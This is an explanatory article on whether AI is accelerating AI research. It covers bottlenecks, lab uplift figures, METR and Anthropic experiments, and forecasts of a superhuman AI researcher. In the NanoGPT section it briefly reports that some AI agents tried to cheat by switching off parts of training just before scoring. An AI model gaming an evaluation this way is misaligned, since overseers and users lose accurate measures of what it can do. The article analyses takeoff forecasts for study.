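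There are hardly any public figures for what AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether data is becoming a larger obstacle. A useful test would be to train a model only on problems that a computer can check, then measure how much it improves at work that a computer can't check. If the skills carry over well, the supply of human writing will matter much less.

### The length of training runs

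A million AI researchers might plan the next model in an afternoon, but they would still have to wait three months or more for it to train. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much this wait would slow an intelligence explosion.

A company could shorten its training runs by making them more efficient. If it needed an eighth as much computing to produce the same model, a 90-day run would take about 11 days on the same hardware. But it would then get the same model sooner instead of a better model after 90 days, so it would have to divide each gain in efficiency between speed and quality.

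Another approach is to keep improving one model after its main training, which takes less time than training a new one. Nobody knows how far this can go before developers need a new model. Companies could help answer this by publishing how much of each new model's capability comes from its main training run and how much from later improvements.

As in Ord's stepwise example, such waits would slow an explosion but would not necessarily prevent one, as long as each new model is much better than the last.

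### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did most research tasks almost instantly, the remaining human tasks would account for nearly all the time research takes. How much this limits progress depends on the share of tasks left to people and on whether extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the most research that a fixed number of people could do with unlimited AI help. If people must do a share *h* of the tasks, the limit is (1/*h*)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup> times what they could do alone. Here σ measures how far one task can substitute for another. It is zero if research needs tasks in fixed proportions, and the paper's baseline is 0.61.

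| Share of tasks that AI can do | Limit if σ is 0 | Limit if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

With σ at 0.61, the last 1% of tasks would be almost no obstacle. For example, AI might analyse old experiments so thoroughly that people would need to design fewer new ones. But that figure comes from a general model of AI in the economy, and nobody has measured how well one AI research task can substitute for another.

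The loop continues only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, and there is no complete list of those tasks. Anthropic has divided its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only overall shares. The paper therefore uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of AI research tasks follow the same pattern as those of the 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.

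Better software accounts for a little under half of that growth, and more hardware for the rest. Even counting only the software part, automation appears to be fast enough. The paper's measure of this is 3.45, and any value above 1 is enough, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, which includes values below that threshold.

This method assumes that tasks are hard to automate because they are long. Some of the most important research tasks are short, such as deciding which of two projects to cancel. An AI might be able to write code for days and still make that decision badly. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

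An explosion in this model requires both that automation spreads quickly enough and that AI keeps getting cheaper to run. If AI could do nearly all the tasks but never got cheaper, the company would have to spread the same amount of AI work across more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The paper warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and the model leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

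In 80% of the simulations, the cost of running AI was a tighter limit than the tasks it couldn't do. Better information about the tasks might change that result. Anthropic could publish its ratings for each category of task and how much staff time each one takes, and update both every few months. If people still did the same few categories of task as the rest were automated, those categories would probably be the bottleneck.

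### Progress on what is easy to check

Even if AI research accelerated, the resulting AI might not be generally superintelligent. AI tends to improve fastest at work that can be tested quickly and reliably. For example, a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. The same is largely true of *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip, because a computer can time them and check their output.

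AI can improve some parts of training only up to a low limit. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. A new design for AI models could bring much larger gains, but it is much harder to test because its benefits may appear only after a large and expensive training run. Research might therefore speed up considerably while AI improves kernels, then slow down when further progress requires a new design. This could make the acceleration short, as in the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

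The loop could also continue but improve only some of an AI's abilities. An AI that gets better at making training more efficient could help produce a successor that is better still at that job, without either AI getting better at managing a hospital or negotiating a treaty. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the narrow abilities that improve algorithms can accelerate by themselves. For broad abilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them by enough, and that might stop if those abilities depend on data that developers can't produce quickly.

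Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Narrow acceleration could still change a great deal, since AI might solve famous problems in mathematics and help design new materials while making slow progress on messier work.

There is some evidence that broad abilities would keep up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, has risen fairly steadily with each multiplication of training compute. If better algorithms work like extra compute, they should keep raising the score too. But dependence on scale casts doubt on that assumption. The index is also built from tests whose answers can be marked, so it may be a poor guide to work where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

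A narrow AI might also find a way to become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues describe one possibility, an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. An AI with such an algorithm could learn a new job much as a person does, without thousands of practice problems with known answers. But an AI that had learned mainly from quick tests might be bad at finding such an algorithm, because a method for learning a job over several months could take several months to test.

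## How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI does a growing share of the work at the companies that build it, but figures on how much people use AI don't alone show how much faster the research goes, because AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If coding took up a fifth of researchers' time and AI did all of it instantly, their research would go only 1.25 times as fast.

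### What the companies count

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

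Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic got more reliable software, but it didn't save four years of research, because it would probably never have given anyone that job. Engineers also have to review what Claude writes, and Anthropic reports that this review has become a bottleneck.

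A newer measure covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. None of the work had reached AL5.

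Anthropic had its own models make these ratings from internal messages and documents, which may not show who thought of a project or how much checking the results needed. The scale can also make a gradual change look sudden. If Claude did most of a task under close direction in February and needed slightly less direction by August, the whole task may move up a level, even though it takes only a little less of the researcher's time.

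OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves, were doing 3.1 hours of work for every hour of human labour. In June they had been working fewer hours than people. If an hour of an agent's work were worth as much as an hour of a person's, OpenAI's research labour would have roughly doubled in about two months.

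OpenAI expects AI to speed up its overall progress by less than its usage figures suggest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents still needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and that they rarely did any high-level planning.

The company's 18 November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. This last weakness could matter a good deal for the feedback loop, which depends on models getting cheaper to run.

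OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks people hand over to agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reported. For example, if half of the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If people learned to hand over three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

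### What researchers report

A more direct approach is to ask people how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a survey METR published in May 2026 estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

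Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, so the answers should leave out most of the extra work that AI makes possible. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than reported, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question. The gap between the two surveys may be real, since Anthropic's staff had a newer model and probably knew better how to use it.

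OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, rather than asking them for a multiplier. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. This is within the range of METR's survey and far below Anthropic's median. However, the question was hypothetical, and a team that lost 40% of its members overnight would suffer for reasons unrelated to AI.

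People also still come up with most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

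Two months and a few interviews are too little to establish a trend. But if agents start to supply ideas, they will take over work that faster coding does not speed up. One researcher told OpenAI that he had no confidence people would keep their advantage for long.

### People with AI, and AI alone

The main reason to distrust these self-reports is a randomised trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

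The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because the models were from early 2025 and the programmers knew their own code unusually well. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. When METR tried to update the result with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the new trial. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the new trial would tend to underestimate its benefit. METR concluded in 2026 that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that it could no longer measure the gain reliably.

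Other experiments let AI work alone, so they are a better guide to whether a feedback loop could run without people. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that people shouldn't expect the same speed-up in real training.

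Agents did much worse in METR's NanoGPT test, where they started from code that volunteers had spent almost two years improving. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. To price their work, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The $2,500 figure comes from valuing that time at $150 an hour.

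METR then let several AI models work on the code from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for experiments and running costs. For each model it calculated an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…* (2026) reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the project.

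The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most of them just adjusted existing settings. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of training just before the end.

The price for human work is very uncertain. It is also an average, and the easiest improvements had already been made by March 2026, so a further 1% may have cost people more than $2,500 too. METR didn't test the models released since, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No people took part, so the study can't show how much a researcher would gain by using the same agents and stopping them when they ran out of good ideas.

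In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a more open-ended problem than making code faster, the AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the gap between what the weak model could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the high score did not mean that the agents had solved the practical problem.

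Agents did worse when experts judged the finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from the AI conference NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't have learned the human answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions themselves, which could have made them harder to satisfy.

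Much of a researcher's judgement goes into deciding what to try next. Anthropic looked for moments in its staff's work with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

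In all 129 of those moments, the person had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be useful for a second opinion when a project is going wrong, but a company that let them make every decision would lose many good choices.

### Whether AI is improving faster

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

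Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which by their conversion adds about 7 points to the index. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement, the index should be rising by about 7 points a year more than before. The difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year is about a third of that. The two figures also come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the difference may not reflect a real acceleration.

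One model did seem to break the trend. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) argued that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Mythos Preview. It also cautioned that the model was apparently larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, so the jump may have come from extra computing power and be followed by slower progress. It added that the score came from Anthropic, which may do better on its internal tests than it would on Epoch's.

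Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had tried to convert Anthropic's score to Epoch's scale and got a less impressive result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that he had used Claude for the conversion and that at least one of the older scores on his graph didn't match the public figure. In September, Naam argued more broadly against an explosion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). On his reading, AI's performance on real research tasks at OpenAI had stayed flat. OpenAI's November figures suggest otherwise, but they cover whatever work its researchers chose to give to AI, so they don't settle the disagreement.

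Anthropic looked for an acceleration in its own progress and reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI. This is important evidence, because the company has better data than outsiders and its staff had reported a much larger gain in their own output. Both findings could be accurate, since a researcher might write programs four times as fast but still wait just as long for a training run, or spend some of the time saved on less promising ideas.

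AI may already be helping to keep the trend steady. As ideas get harder to find, the same researchers would make slower progress each year without more help. The index also lags behind the research, because developers have to turn new ideas into a model, train it and test it. Much of the research behind a model released in autumn 2026 took place months earlier, when OpenAI's agents were doing far less. A large effect from this year's agents may therefore not show up in the index until 2027.

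### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how much AI would have to help before progress could keep accelerating without more people or hardware. Of the three factors in their condition, they have figures for the return to research and for how much better algorithms improve AI. They can therefore work out how strongly research effort would have to respond to better AI:

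1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms should raise a model's score by as much as doubling its training compute, which is about 4.5 points on the Epoch index.
2. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so the return to research is about 1. Each doubling of efficiency then requires twice as much research effort to keep up the same pace.
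3. The 4.5-point improvement in AI must therefore at least double research effort, or progress will slow down.
4. Spread evenly, this is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point. The 6.5 is the number of points that the index gains when compute rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.72.

The 15% is a continuously compounded rate, so a gain of 16 points would have to multiply research effort by *e*<sup>16/6.5</sup>, or about twelve.

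Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of Sonnet and that, by the time of Opus, it had raised their output fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported. The natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16, is about 0.09, so each point raised output by about 9%. On these figures the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, even though the calculation takes the fourfold estimate at face value.

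The calculation also combines Anthropic staff's estimate of the benefit of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8's 16-point lead over the older model. If Mythos Preview's lead was larger than 16 points, the gain per point was less than 9%.

A more important problem is that research effort also depends on hardware for experiments, so making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple it. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the total rises only about 1.6-fold. This is about 3% for each point, a fifth of what the loop would require.

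But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If AI gave no benefit during the first 8 points and the whole fourfold benefit during the last 8, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. If labour was only a third of research effort, the gain would still be only about 6%. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is probably becoming more responsive to better AI, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

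The threshold depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort grows threefold a year.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
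| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | about 790-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 3-fold |

The lowest two figures are estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for small and for frontier training runs, and cover only pre-training. The highest covers all stages of training. If that figure is right, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would already be more than enough, provided the uplift was a gain in total research effort. The break-even point is a return of about 1.8.

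The index gives some reason to doubt the tenfold figure. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth continued while algorithms improved tenfold a year, the index should have risen by about 24 or 25 points a year. With a threefold improvement in algorithms, it should have risen by 16 to 18 points, which is much closer to the actual trend. But data on training compute since 2024 are poor, and a tenfold improvement would fit the trend if companies had almost stopped increasing the compute they use to train their best models.

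The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because companies have begun to spend much more on running agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means that research effort now grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the return to research falls to about 0.7, and the loop would need about 22% more research effort for each point. Spending far more on agents without getting faster progress would therefore indicate a weaker loop.

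In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who worked on the paper, call its calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is a reason to doubt that AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, but it is much weaker evidence about next year, because a modest rise in either the return to research or AI's usefulness could change the answer.

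Anthropic could test the threshold directly by randomly assigning Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 to different research teams and comparing the teams' progress. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the Epoch index, so at a return of 1, the loop would meet the threshold if switching to the newer model raised total research productivity by 15%. The teams would have to do research with measurable results, and the trial would have to last long enough to include the time spent waiting for experiments. Otherwise it would measure how quickly people finish their tasks, which may have little to do with how quickly AI improves.

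## How AI timelines are forecast and how forecasts have fared

Forecasters turn evidence like this into dates in four main ways. Some extend a trend, which works if whatever has driven progress keeps growing at the same pace. Some model what drives the trend, which lets them allow for AI speeding up its own development, but they have to guess any numbers nobody has measured. Others survey AI researchers, who know the technology well but aren't necessarily good at predicting its progress. Panels and public forecasting platforms rely on people who practise forecasting, mostly on events a few months or years away. It is unclear how well that skill carries over to questions that may take decades to settle.

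### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely used trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

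An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months, and METR's data from January 2026 showed a doubling time of about three months since 2024.

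In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. From then to mid-2028 is 27 months, so extending the trend takes three steps:

1. Divide 27 by the doubling time. A doubling time of four months gives 6.75 doublings.
2. Raise 2 to that power. The horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>6.75</sup>, or about 108.
3. Multiply by the starting figure. Sixteen hours becomes about 1,700 hours.

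The table repeats this for other doubling times and for the stricter horizon at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. That horizon started at 3.1 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in 27 months | 50% horizon in mid-2028 | 80% horizon in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 512-fold | about 8,200 hours | about 1,600 hours |
| 4 months | 108-fold | about 1,700 hours | about 330 hours |
| 7 months | 14-fold | about 230 hours | about 45 hours |

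A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the 50% column ranges from about four years of work down to six weeks. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. A four-month doubling time gives that result at either level of reliability. With a seven-month doubling time, an AI that had to succeed 80% of the time could complete only projects of about a week.

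METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what those tasks could measure, so METR could tell that the model did well but not how much longer a task it could handle. This uncertainty affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every figure in the 50% column would double, and the AI would reach each level one doubling time sooner. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven makes the final figure seven times smaller, and the difference grows with the length of the forecast.

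It is harder to say what the hours mean. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but widely different horizons.

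Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizon estimates based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both measures grow at the same rate, the gap only delays progress on real work by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI would reach any given level on OpenAI's real work about 20 months later than on METR's tasks. But Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer. So far, the evidence for this slower growth is four months of data from one company, and it depends on which tasks people chose to give to agents.

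METR's newest results also suggest that progress is uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

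Even if the measure is sound, the trend may not last. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off and because small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. Someone who expects a slowdown therefore needs a reason beyond the trend itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, for example, predicted that horizon growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing. By November METR had reported no such slowdown, though the forecast also covers 2027.

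### Adding the feedback loop

A straight extrapolation leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model that includes this speed-up. The model's first milestone is an *automated coder*, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

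The model requires an estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would have, and nobody knows what that horizon is. In the same update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one year at 80% reliability because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast milestone forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the need to choose a horizon a huge weakness of the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and they doubted that any finite horizon was the right one.

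They preferred to extrapolate uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's engineers. The method subtracts 1 from the uplift and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If engineers are 1.5 times as productive with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings raise it to 4, which makes them five times as productive. Uplift is much closer to the milestone, but the method depends on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

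In November 2026 the group's forecasts changed sharply. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main figures. Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI.

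Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before. The calculation is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's September statement that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone comes when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached similar dates in several ways:

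| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

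These dates are less independent than they look in the table, because the methods share a lot of data about one company in one year. The third method also depends heavily on recent changes. Cunningham and colleagues thought the gain from each index point was growing, and Lifland and colleagues assume it will keep growing at its recent rate.

The February date needs particular caution. The full model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. These runs were unusual by the model's own standards, and the AI in them tended to be already about as good as a median researcher at choosing what to work on. If progress sped up for some reason that the model leaves out, these runs could be a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but couldn't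 reach a firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae reports that the index covers work that is easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It also reports that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period METR used for comparison. Still, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the visit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

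The bottom of METR's range implies a much less dramatic forecast. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. METR's lowest plausible figure is therefore roughly what a well-informed forecaster had predicted, though its central estimate is a surprise.

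Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### Why the dates differ by decades

Other forecasts give much later dates. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, combines its users' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, surveys a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier questions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys thousands of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. All the dates below are medians, except the 35–65% range.

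| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | Replace a company's software engineers | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Outperform top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a fixed set of tests for "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
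| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a harder set, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |

Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Metaculus users expect AI to pass the harder set of tests four years later than the easier one. An automated coder has to be good only at software, while the AI Impacts definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

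Wording can matter even more than the definition. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and that their answers depended on the wording.

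The 2050 forecast is conditional, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts on the panel expect. They gave a median chance of 80% that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 date assumes that this happens. Someone who holds both views gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not comes after 2050.

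Forecasts also go out of date. In 2022, AI Impacts' median was around 2060. A year later it was 2047, and a more recent figure is 2042. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel six months before that report, and Metaculus's figures also predate it.

These differences can't explain the whole gap. The Institute's panel and the AI Futures group were forecasting fairly similar things, and the AI Futures definition is, if anything, more demanding, because it requires AI to beat top experts. The AI Futures forecasters give roughly even odds that such AI will exist before 2028, while the panel's median is more than twenty years later. Even if the panel revised its forecast as much as Lifland did, about 20 years of the gap would remain. The remaining gap is a real disagreement about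 whether progress in software and AI research will soon carry over to the rest of intellectual work.

### Forecasting the takeoff

Far fewer people have systematically forecast what happens after AI starts to do AI research. In a small 2025 study by METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

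METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that both figures may have been too low. Its central estimate for October 2026 is a speed-up of about two, with three at the very top of the range. A threefold speed-up therefore probably hasn't happened yet, but the central estimate is much of the way there with more than two years left. However, the estimate covers one company and only well-defined tasks. A threefold speed-up could also happen without an intelligence explosion, since it would fit three years of progress into one year, not into months.

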